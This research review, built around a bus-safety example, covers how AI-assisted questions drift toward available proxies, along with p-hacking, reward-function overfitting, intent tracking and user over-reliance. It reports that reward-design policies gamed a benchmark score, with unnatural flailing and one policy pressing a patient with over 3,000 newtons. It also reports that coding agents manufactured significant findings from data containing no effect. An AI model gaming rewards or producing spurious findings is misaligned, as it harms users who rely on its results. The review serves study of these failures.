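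Fourati and colleagues consider influence unacceptable when it is manipulative, meaning that it undermines a person's ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect it. They also warn of *target collapse*, in which a system narrows many people's aims to the few options it makes prominent. In a city government, for example, officials in housing, policing and transport might start with different worries and all end up asking about concession boardings.

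### Would the official go back?

A practical test is to ask what the official would do if the missing data became available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster explains why the official's current satisfaction is not enough. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Denying him the grapes then seems to do him no harm, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify the denial. An official's satisfaction with the boardings list is an equally poor reason not to carry out a survey.

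If the official would go straight back to the question about fear once the survey became available, the boardings question was probably a substitution. The assistant can check this without waiting for the survey by asking, "If we had a survey of how safe older passengers feel, would you use it instead of this list?" It should also ask what the official would use the survey for, because an official who cares about ridership might also want it, to explain why passengers left.

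A "no" is harder to interpret. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) distinguishes several ways in which people stop pursuing what they can't have. Some habitually dwell on its faults, but easily drop the habit once they can have it. Others really do stop wanting it, which Breakey calls *Hellenistic adaptation* after the Stoics and Epicureans. They might not pursue it again even if they could, although the limit is what made them stop wanting it.

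Breakey argues that this second kind of change is often reasonable, partly because people are happier without desires they can't satisfy. That argument is much weaker for the official. If the official stops caring about fear because nobody has measured it, it is the older passengers who suffer.

### Does the official accept the proxy once its gap is clear?

The assistant can also explain how the proxy might fail and see whether the official still wants it. Officials can easily accept a general warning that boardings are an imperfect measure without thinking about it. The assistant would do better to name a case where the two aims lead to different choices, such as the frightening hospital route that passengers can't avoid. If the official wants to spend money there anyway, fear still matters to them. Because preferences can depend on how the question is asked, the assistant could present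 the case both as a choice between two routes and as a question about how to divide the budget.

Acceptance alone does not show that the new question is what the official meant. People knowingly use imperfect proxies all the time. The answer is more informative in combination with the previous test:

| Would use the survey instead? | Accepts boardings after hearing about the gap? | Likely explanation |
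|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The official had mistaken the list for an answer about fear |
| Yes | Yes | The official still cares about fear and is using boardings for now |
| No | Yes | The official has a clearer aim, or has adapted to the data |
| No | No | Neither question fits, and the assistant should ask about the purpose again |

An official in the second row has made a compromise, which may be sensible. The assistant should keep a record of the original question and label the list as a stand-in. The third row is the difficult one because clarification and adaptation produce the same answers.

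### Does the order of disclosure change the aim?

Fourati and colleagues propose a test that could help with the third row, but they have not run it. If people start with similar, fixed aims, different but equally plausible sequences of suggestions should lead them to much the same place. If their aims form along the way, the sequence may affect where they end up.

In the bus case, researchers could randomly assign officials to hear about the boardings data first and the possibility of a survey later, or the reverse. After hearing about both, each official would write down the aim in their own words and divide a budget among the same set of routes. If the officials who heard about boardings first gave them more weight, the order would have shaped the aim.

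Fourati and colleagues acknowledge that unstable preferences, incomplete explanations and ordinary changes of mind can look like target emergence. Random assignment and large enough groups would reduce much of this noise, and repeating a few routes would show how consistent each official was. But an order effect would not show whether the influence was good or bad, because helpful discussion and manipulation can both produce one.

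Both groups could also end with the same question without having started with the same aim. If the assistant can analyse only boardings, both may end up asking about boardings because they have no other option. This is why the officials should write their aims in their own words instead of picking them from a menu.

The experiment also compares groups, and the same official can't go through both orders. To judge an individual case, the assistant could ask the official to write down the purpose before seeing any menu, and to give a reason if the purpose later changes. "We can only measure boardings" would no longer apply if the city had better data, so it suggests substitution. "This budget is meant to win back passengers" would apply however much data the city had, so it suggests clarification. People can make up respectable reasons afterwards, but an official who has to write one down may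 notice that the only reason is the data.

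## When a question is fitted too closely to the data at hand

A question can express what the official wants to know and still give an answer that doesn't hold next year. Suppose the official does want to win back lost passengers, and asks whether concession boardings fall after incidents. Comparing the week before with the week after shows no clear fall. The official tries a month, then only evening buses, then leaves out the school holidays, and finally sees a clear fall. Each change has a sensible reason, but the last version may have found a fall only because of chance patterns in these records, and running it on the same records again can't reveal that.

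### What the data contain and how the outcome turned out

The official gets two kinds of feedback while revising. *Content feedback* is about what the data contain. Here, the official learns that concession fares have their own code, that the records begin in 2023, and that the card readers on one route failed in spring. *Outcome feedback* is about the answer, in this case whether boardings fell after incidents.

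An official who revises a question after learning what the data contain does little harm to a later test, because the official would have made the same change whichever way boardings had moved. Revising the question after seeing results makes later tests on the same data unreliable, because the official keeps the versions that look promising and drops the others.

We can tell content feedback from outcome feedback by asking what would change if the incident dates were shuffled, so that each incident kept its route but got another incident's date. The fields, the period covered and the monthly boardings would stay the same, so learning about them is content feedback. Any fall in boardings after incidents would probably change or vanish, so learning about it is outcome feedback. A chart of monthly boardings is a good preview of the data, but it can also reveal the outcome to an official who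 remembers when the worst incidents happened.

### How false findings add up

Analysts commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that strong no more than 5% of the time. A single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false finding when there is no real effect. If the official tries *k* independent versions of the question, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

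which is 22.6% for five versions and 40.1% for ten.

The official's versions are not independent because they share most of their boardings, so the true figure is probably lower. But one question can contain many tests. If the assistant checks 40 routes separately and incidents have no effect on any of them, it will still flag about two on average.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of five tests has to reach 1%. This requires knowing how many tests there were, which can be hard to determine. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even if an analyst runs only one test. This happens when the analyst makes reasonable choices after looking at the data, but would have made different ones if the data had looked different. In their notation, the result is *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where *y* is the data and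 φ stands for the analyst's choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. An ordinary p-value is calculated as if φ did not depend on *y*.

In one example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the theory, and the researcher would feel that only one test made sense given the data.

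Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for tests they never ran, because a p-value is a statement about data that might have occurred. Anyone who relies on one therefore has to consider what they would have done with those data. Gelman and Loken's evidence about actual researchers is circumstantial. They point to two similar studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, and both found significant results. This shows that the teams could have compared different days, but not that either would have done so with other data.

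Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use a simple case to show how large the effect can be. An agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value, so a stronger-looking result is more likely to be picked. If there is no real effect, the first analysis will be significant at the 5% level in 9.75% of the cases where the agent reports it. This equals the chance of at least one false finding in two independent tests (1 − 0.95²), although the agent reports only one analysis.

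The official can keep revising. Gelman and Loken consider it completely reasonable for good scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data. They object to presenting the refined hypothesis as though the same data had then tested it.

### Fitting a specification to one tool

Repeated revision can also fit a specification to the tool that carries it out. The best study of this, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), concerns reward functions for training AI agents. People usually write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the function. In the study's survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

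The researchers then watched 30 people who each had an hour to train an agent for a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, choosing the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings. The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train agents. They received $40, plus another $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

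The world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants could have rewarded the agent only for not being hungry, and every available algorithm could have learned from that. All but one participant added other rewards or penalties, and they tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each.

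Booth and colleagues checked the results for two separate faults:

- **The reward function did not express the task.** They worked out the best possible behaviour under each participant's rule and compared it with the best behaviour for the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rules passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of participants had submitted a rule that failed in at least one layout.
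- **The reward function was overfitted.** They retrained agents with three standard algorithms, using every rule a participant had tried. They counted a participant's final rule as overfitted if one that the participant had discarded did much better with at least one algorithm. This happened to 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rules and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts.

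One participant discarded a rule under which an agent later spent 138,092 training steps not hungry. Under the rule the participant submitted, an agent trained with the same algorithm spent 1,031 steps not hungry.

Rules usually failed to express the task because a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, while most participants (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave better states more points. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being both. The best strategy under this rule was to stand at the water and drink forever.

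The 68% figure may include rules that were poor in general rather than too closely fitted to one tool, because the researchers did not test the final rules with each participant's own algorithm and settings. The study also had no group that wrote a single rule and stopped, so it can't show that revision made the rules worse. The paper's computer experiments are better evidence that reward functions depend on the tool. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed, then changed one setting, the weight the algorithm gives to future rewards, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

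The researchers had told the participants exactly what counted as success. The official has no such definition to return to, and so is more likely to accept whatever version of the question the assistant handles well.

A prompt can also be fitted too closely to one model, as could happen if the official has a language model mark the frightening incident reports and rewords the instructions until the results look right. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested whether false results carry over from one model to the next. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when almost certainly none were. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models.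 In 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second, a combination that produced a false effect with one model did not produce it with the next model released.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted 53% as a false effect when the true value was 50%, and they used only 100 pairs of days. Some of the effects may have disappeared because they were chance results.

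### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Language models now automate much of this trial and error. They write a reward function, train a simulated robot with it, look at the results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark published in October 2026, compares six such methods on tasks that include walking, crawling and helping patients. It also tests 30 features of these methods, such as giving the model a summary of earlier feedback. Only four of the features clearly helped across the tasks and methods tested, so most ideas that had looked promising in one setting did not reliably work in others.

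High scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour either. Of 67 policies (trained ways of acting) for a humanoid robot's walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the robots flailed about and human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

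The human check used only two raters, both authors. They agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). This weaker agreement is a bigger problem for subtle cases than for the flailing, which few people would call natural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's score, which any method that searched hard enough for high scores could have exploited.

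The same study shows that repeated revision doesn't have to overfit. The researchers built their method by trying 24 configurations on four tasks. When they excluded every task used in development, it still outranked the method they had started from. But it didn't consistently produce natural behaviour on the humanoid and patient-care tasks. New tasks can reveal whether a method was fitted too closely to the old ones, but if they use similarly flawed scores, they won't reveal that the scores are wrong. Likewise, next year's boarding data could confirm that boardings fall after incidents without showing that fear is the reason.

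### Keeping some data sealed

One remedy is to withhold part of the data until the question is settled. *ASPIRE*, a system built by Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026), does this for engineers who want equations that describe how a machine behaves. An AI agent explores the training and validation data, proposes several models and recommends one. Separate software records the recommendation before testing the models on data that the agent cannot access.

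The user can begin with only data files. In one session, the agent examined the training data from a mobile robot, worked out what the columns probably meant and asked six questions about what it could not determine from the data. After the first round of modelling, the user saw the test errors but the agent did not. The user then asked for simpler equations and for evidence supporting two of the terms. The agent found that only five of the 450 training samples were relevant to one of them, and withdrew both models that used the terms. The system labelled this second round *test-informed* because the user had seen test results before asking for changes.

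The label is a good idea for any assistant that answers questions about data. It warns later readers that the test was no longer independent, while still letting people revise. But the evidence for it is thin. The user was one of the authors, and the recommended model had the same test error in both rounds, so the session couldn't show whether the label keeps anyone from trusting a result too much. Derner and colleagues also acknowledge using the test data while developing the system.

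Testing on sealed data cannot reveal every fault. In another experiment, the agent modelled a motor-driven disc with and without a description of the equipment. The average test errors were nearly identical, at 0.0417 radians with the description and 0.0408 without it. But all five models the agent recommended without the description broke a basic physical requirement, because they allowed a motionless disc to accelerate away from its resting position with the motor off. The disc was rarely at rest in the test data, so this fault barely affected the average error.

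For the official, the main drawback is having less data to explore. The city could seal the latest six months, or a third of its routes, but a night route with only two incidents has too few to divide. The sealed data also provide only one clean test, so an official who looks at the result and then changes the question again needs new data to test the new version. Someone still working out what to ask should therefore leave the test results closed for as long as possible, even if the assistant offers to show them after every round.

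### Correcting the p-value afterwards

Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent explore all the data, then correct its result afterwards. They first measured how bad the problem was. They gave four recent AI agents simulated data on an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the data sets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%.

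Nobody can make a human analyst forget the data and start again, but anyone can reset an AI agent. The correction uses this:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports an analysis with p-value *p*.
2. The software draws many smaller samples from the data and runs that same analysis on each.
3. It sorts the samples by whether the analysis gives a p-value of *p* or lower.
4. It starts the agent afresh on samples from both groups and counts how often the agent picks the same analysis again.

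The corrected p-value is *p* × λ, where

λ = *P*(the agent picks this analysis, given a p-value of *p* or lower) ÷ *P*(the agent picks this analysis).

If the agent picks the analysis equally often whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. In one application, GPT-6 Luna studied whether immigration reduces support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate". The replays gave a λ of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

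The correction prevents false findings well but misses more real ones. The table shows how often each test found a significant effect in the simulated employment data, with GPT-6 Luna and 240 replays per analysis.

| True effect on employment | Test fixed in advance | Agent's own p-value | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% by design | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
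| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

The replays also take time and money, and the immigration analysis needed 1,000 of them. An agent given a vague request may rarely choose the same analysis twice. In the simulation with no effect, 19 of 99 analyses never recurred in 640 replays, so they had no corrected p-value to report.

Asking the agent to correct for its own search takes less computation than the replay method but is unreliable. In a study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053. On smaller samples of the same data, the agent's count ranged from 6 to 194. It counted only the analyses it had run and left out those it would have run on different data, the omission that Gelman and Loken describe.

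The most serious limitation for the official is that Gunsilius and colleagues assume the user wrote the request without seeing the data and did not change it in response to results. Their software can replay the agent, so their method corrects for the choices the agent made after receiving the final question. It does not correct for the three versions the official had already tried, because the software can't replay the official's decisions.

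### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration does cover the person's choices, because a dated plan of the question and the analysis shows whether either changed later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes the purpose of preregistration as making research legible rather than restricting creativity. Preregistration works only if the outcome is still unknown when the plan is registered. If the official registers the evening-bus question after seeing that boardings fell on evening buses, the plan doesn't protect against fitting the question to the data.

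The problem is worse when a language model does the measuring, because the analyst can run it again at any time. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the prompts and settings, along with rules for which models qualify, and then using the first qualifying model released afterwards. In their own test of this procedure, seven of 11 combinations had produced a false effect with the previous model, and only one of those seven did so with the new one. This result is encouraging, but the test was small. The official would also still be using the same bus records, so the procedure would protect against instructions tuned to one model but not against a comparison chosen because of this year's boardings.

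Preregistration is hardest for someone who doesn't yet know what to ask. If looking at results changes the official's standards (criteria drift), an early plan will commit the city to testing a question that nobody cares about any more. It is better to explore first and register later. The official can use this year's records to try as many versions of the question as seem useful, check that the chosen one is not a substitution, and write it down along with how large a fall would count. The assistant then tests it once, on boardings made after the plan was written.

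This means waiting perhaps six months, and the city may have to spend the budget sooner. In that case, the official can still use the fall in boardings to decide where to look first, for example by surveying passengers on the two or three routes where boardings fell most. But the official should tell colleagues how many attempts it took to find this pattern.

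## What happens after the question has been revised

By the time the official has a good question, the conversation also contains several earlier, worse versions of it. The assistant has to answer the latest version without mixing in parts of the others, and the official has to check that it did. If either fails to do this, the official may not get a useful answer, even to a question that states exactly what they want.

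### Following a request that changes

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned ordinary test problems into conversations by working backwards. They took problems with known answers and invented earlier messages in which the user had left something out, given a different detail or wanted a related task. The last message always brings the user to the original problem, so the original answer still applies. The invented users change their requests in three ways, all of which could happen in the bus case:

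| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding a detail | "Only count incidents at stops" |
| Correcting a detail | "Compare months, not weeks" |
| Switching to a related task | Moving from the routes older people fear to the routes where concession boardings fell |

The researchers gave nine models school maths problems, database questions, web research and software repairs. In the main test, each kind of change happened twice, so a conversation had up to seven user messages. The table compares accuracy when the user gave the whole problem in one message with accuracy at the end of a changing conversation.

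| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 99.0% → 80.5% | 98.0% → 82.0% | 96.5% → 78.5% |
| Database questions | 80% → 71% | 75% → 72% | 76% → 53% |
| Web research | 65% → 57% | 51% → 40% | 36% → 15% |
| Software repair | 86% → 80% | 86% → 84% | 76% → 76% |

Three other models fell to zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues say that agents such as GPT-5.1 had used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so those scores probably reflect the limit more than whether the models understood the user.

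Models usually had the most trouble when users switched tasks. On the database questions, GPT-5.5 scored 76% when users only added details, 77% when they only corrected them and 65% when they only switched tasks. In web research, however, the same model did worst when details arrived gradually (46%, against 62% after switches). In the maths conversations, the researchers also had GPT-5.1 describe after each message what the user currently wanted. Its descriptions scored 96% when users had corrected two details but 82% when they had switched tasks twice. Some of the wrong answers therefore probably came from losing track of the request rather than from bad arithmetic.

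This is a problem for the official, because changing a question about fear to one about boardings changes the task but keeps some of the old details. The invented users also typed only what was new in each message, as people tend to do, so the model had to assemble the full request.

When the researchers added a correct summary of everything the user currently wanted to each message, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database questions with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. The researchers knew the right summary in advance, but a real assistant would have to write its own. The main comparison also compares one message with as many as seven, so the length of the conversation may explain part of the drop in accuracy. OpenAI's newer models may do better.

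### When the user does not announce the change

Tack and colleagues' users announce their changes with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention". *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a test in which simulated users are less helpful. The opening request contains a deliberate fault, such as a missing requirement or a false premise. The user may then change goals during the conversation, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider, and does not spell out the new goal. The user also has limited patience. Every question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When it runs low, the agent has to act on what it knows.

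The bus assistant could easily cause such a change by asking what the list is for. The official might realise that the real worry was lost passengers but reply only "the spring budget".

The researchers ran the same tasks with users whose goals stayed fixed and users whose goals could change. The tasks involved online shopping and customer service for a retailer and an airline. The table gives success rates for three versions of an agent, first with fixed goals and then with changing goals.

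| Task | Never asks | Asks questions | Asks, keeps notes, checks its work and learns from past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 61.6% → 52.5% | 62.5% → 54.8% | 62.7% → 58.0% |
| Retail service | 73.4% → 49.9% | 86.9% → 67.6% | 86.4% → 71.4% |
| Airline service | 56.9% → 46.6% | 62.5% → 55.3% | 63.1% → 59.5% |

The most elaborate agent had almost no advantage over plain asking when goals stayed fixed, but its performance dropped less when they changed. Its success rate on the retail tasks still fell by 15 points.

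In the retail tasks, the agent that simply asked questions drew out 82% of what users had left unsaid when goals were fixed, but only 42% when goals could change. Zhang and colleagues also found that 72% of this agent's failed attempts in the retail tasks matched a goal the user had since dropped, compared with only 8% in shopping, so outdated goals are a serious problem in some settings and a minor one in others.

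An agent can succeed without fully understanding the user. When users' goals changed, the agent that asked questions succeeded on 31% of retail tasks after learning everything the user had left unsaid, and on another 32% without learning all of it. An official who gets a useful list could also have been lucky, and the next request might go wrong.

All of these users were simulated, but Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from an AI agent that people used for real work. Among the sessions on which two AI judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings than comparable sessions without a mismatch. The company that runs the agent does not allow the researchers to release the data, so outsiders can't check the figures.

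### Using the reply

A clarifying question helps only if the system then handles the reply correctly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) separates asking the question from using the reply, drawing on conversations about companies' financial tables. In one of them, a user asks for the percentage change in a food company's net sales "in that period". The assistant should ask which product, and the user replies, "Frozen Kefir". To reach the answer of 12.76%, the assistant has to combine that product with the years from an earlier message and the figures in the table.

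Su and Healey trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on examples of such conversations. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask in 68% and 71% of cases. But when they chose correctly, their final answers were correct only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is now answering after the clarification.

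Their figures don't quite establish that. The simulated user replied "irrelevant" if the model asked about the wrong thing, but the score still counted this as a correct decision to ask followed by a wrong answer. Some of the failures after clarification are therefore failures to ask a useful question. The two models were also poor at the task overall, answering only 38% and 36% of the unambiguous questions correctly. In the ABISS experiments, newer models did almost as well after a relevant reply as with full information. The weakness may therefore be found mainly in small, older models, but the distinction between asking and answering is still useful for testing assistants.

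### People check less after answering questions

Well-chosen clarifying questions improve the answer, but they can also change how carefully people read it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people. Each person used an AI assistant for three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Half the participants got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

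Each decision had three parts, and each part paired a stated requirement with a preference that the person had not yet expressed. For the smart lock, installation had to happen within a week, but the person could choose between installing it themselves and having someone else do it. The researchers prepared the answers in advance. Each participant saw three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For instance, an answer might fit a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the broken one by comparing the answer with the list.

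| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the participant named the breach | 38% | 30% |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

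The differences in the table are statistically significant except the one in naming the breach (p = .14). Participants also reviewed correct answers faster after the questions, so the time saved did not come only from overlooking errors. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups.

The questions made participants more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers. Participants accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 points without the questions and 24 points with them. They apparently became less demanding but no worse at telling good answers from bad.

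Some of the extra acceptance was also justified, because answers in the group with the questions followed participants' preferences, while those in the other group matched them only by chance. Requests to change an answer because of a preference fell from 19% to 11%. People have fewer reasons to send back a faulty answer that otherwise suits them, even if they read it just as carefully.

The clearest sign of a blind spot comes from comparisons within the group that answered questions. Participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the breach was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was in the part that no question had covered. They named the breach in 23% of the faulty answers in the first case and 37% in the second. Both differences are significant.

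Suppose the official in the bus case says to leave out the school holidays, and the assistant asks whether to compare weeks or months. The official chooses months and gets a list that compares months but still includes the August school holidays. Based on these results, the official would be more likely to overlook this error than one in something the assistant had never asked about.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or they may relax when they see their own choice reflected in the answer. The study can't separate the two, because the paragraphs on topics the questions covered were also the ones that followed participants' choices.

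Vague doubts did little to stop participants from accepting a faulty paragraph. At the end, the researchers explained each breach and asked whether participants had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the problem, 90% of those where they said they had only suspected something, and 92% of those where they had noticed nothing. They may have exaggerated their suspicions once they knew the answer.

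The questions led participants to accept 15 more of every 100 correct answers and 13 more of every 100 faulty ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm an error does. If accepting a faulty answer does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the change is worthwhile when more than about 46% of answers are correct. If it does five times as much harm, more than about 81% have to be correct. This calculation leaves out the improvement in the answers themselves, which would favour asking the questions.

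Other kinds of error may be even harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, only six found a broken requirement, and only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. An error in how the assistant counted boardings would be more like the factual error than the broken requirement.

Most importantly for the official, the questions were about preferences, not gaps in data. An official who hears that the city has no records of fear might take this as a warning and examine the next answer more closely. The official might also examine it less closely, because an assistant that admits one limit can seem to have dealt with all of them. Researchers could find out which happens with almost the same design, by replacing the preference questions with a report of missing data and planting the same breaches.

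### Whether admitting uncertainty prompts checking

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from studies of assistants that express doubt or show their evidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on half of them. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words.

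None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. People who saw scores for each step clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches than people who saw no scores. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI slightly more often, in 73% of cases against 67%. A score for the whole answer changed neither agreement nor checking, though it made people less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that scores for each step let people judge reliability without leaving the page. That would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The three displays also looked very different, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences in behavior.

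The wording of an AI system's answer can also affect how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the experiment used an AI search engine for medical information. "I have no records of how passengers feel" is different because it specifies what information is missing instead of expressing general doubt.

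Records of real conversations are consistent with a small effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. Users did both more often after an answer that expressed uncertainty, and the balance shifted slightly towards asking for support. But assistants probably express uncertainty more often when their answers are weak, and users tend to question weak answers anyway. The transcripts also don't show whether users checked the answers elsewhere.

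People often had little they could check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address.

Showing people the evidence for an answer does not reliably change what they do with the answer. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed claims from an AI system's answers about research papers alongside the supporting evidence. They trusted the system less than when they used an ordinary interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

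Fact-checkers in another experiment made much more use of evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of its 208 participants opened both documents supplied with every claim they judged. Participants used the AI's verdict in 63% of cases when the AI was highly certain and 47% when it was not, and they still followed 36% of its incorrect advice. They may have opened the documents because their task was to check claims. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), which used a similar fact-checking task, people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. An official who has just had a satisfying conversation with the assistant may therefore be among the least likely to open the boarding records.

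### Practices for the official and the designer

Several practices follow from these results, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Restate the full current question to the assistant in every message | Tested on one model, where it recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost after task switches |
| Write out the final question in a new conversation | Tested indirectly, since models usually did better when the whole request came in one message |
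| Have the assistant keep notes on requirements and check its answer against them | Tested with simulated users, where it added two to four points to the success rate of asking alone |
| Show the original and revised questions beside the answer | Not tested in any of these studies |
| Show which requirements the assistant has checked, separately from the preferences it asked about | Proposed by Zheng and colleagues, not tested |
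| Have the assistant run extra checks on the topics it asked about | Proposed by Zheng and colleagues, not tested |
| After the answer, ask the person to compare it with their requirements | Similar prompts have reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, but not yet in tests that followed clarifying questions |

The official can start a new conversation without waiting for anyone to redesign the assistant. But the new conversation won't include the question about fear, so the official should keep a copy of it elsewhere.

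Showing the original and revised questions beside the answer would solve that problem. The official would see "routes older people avoid because they feel unsafe" directly above "routes where concession boardings fell after incidents", and would almost certainly notice the difference. But Zheng and colleagues warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could strengthen the impression that it needs no more attention, and an official might likewise take the pair of questions as proof that the assistant had dealt with both. A test should therefore measure how many people notice that the revised question leaves out fear, and whether they do anything about it, before asking whether they like the display.
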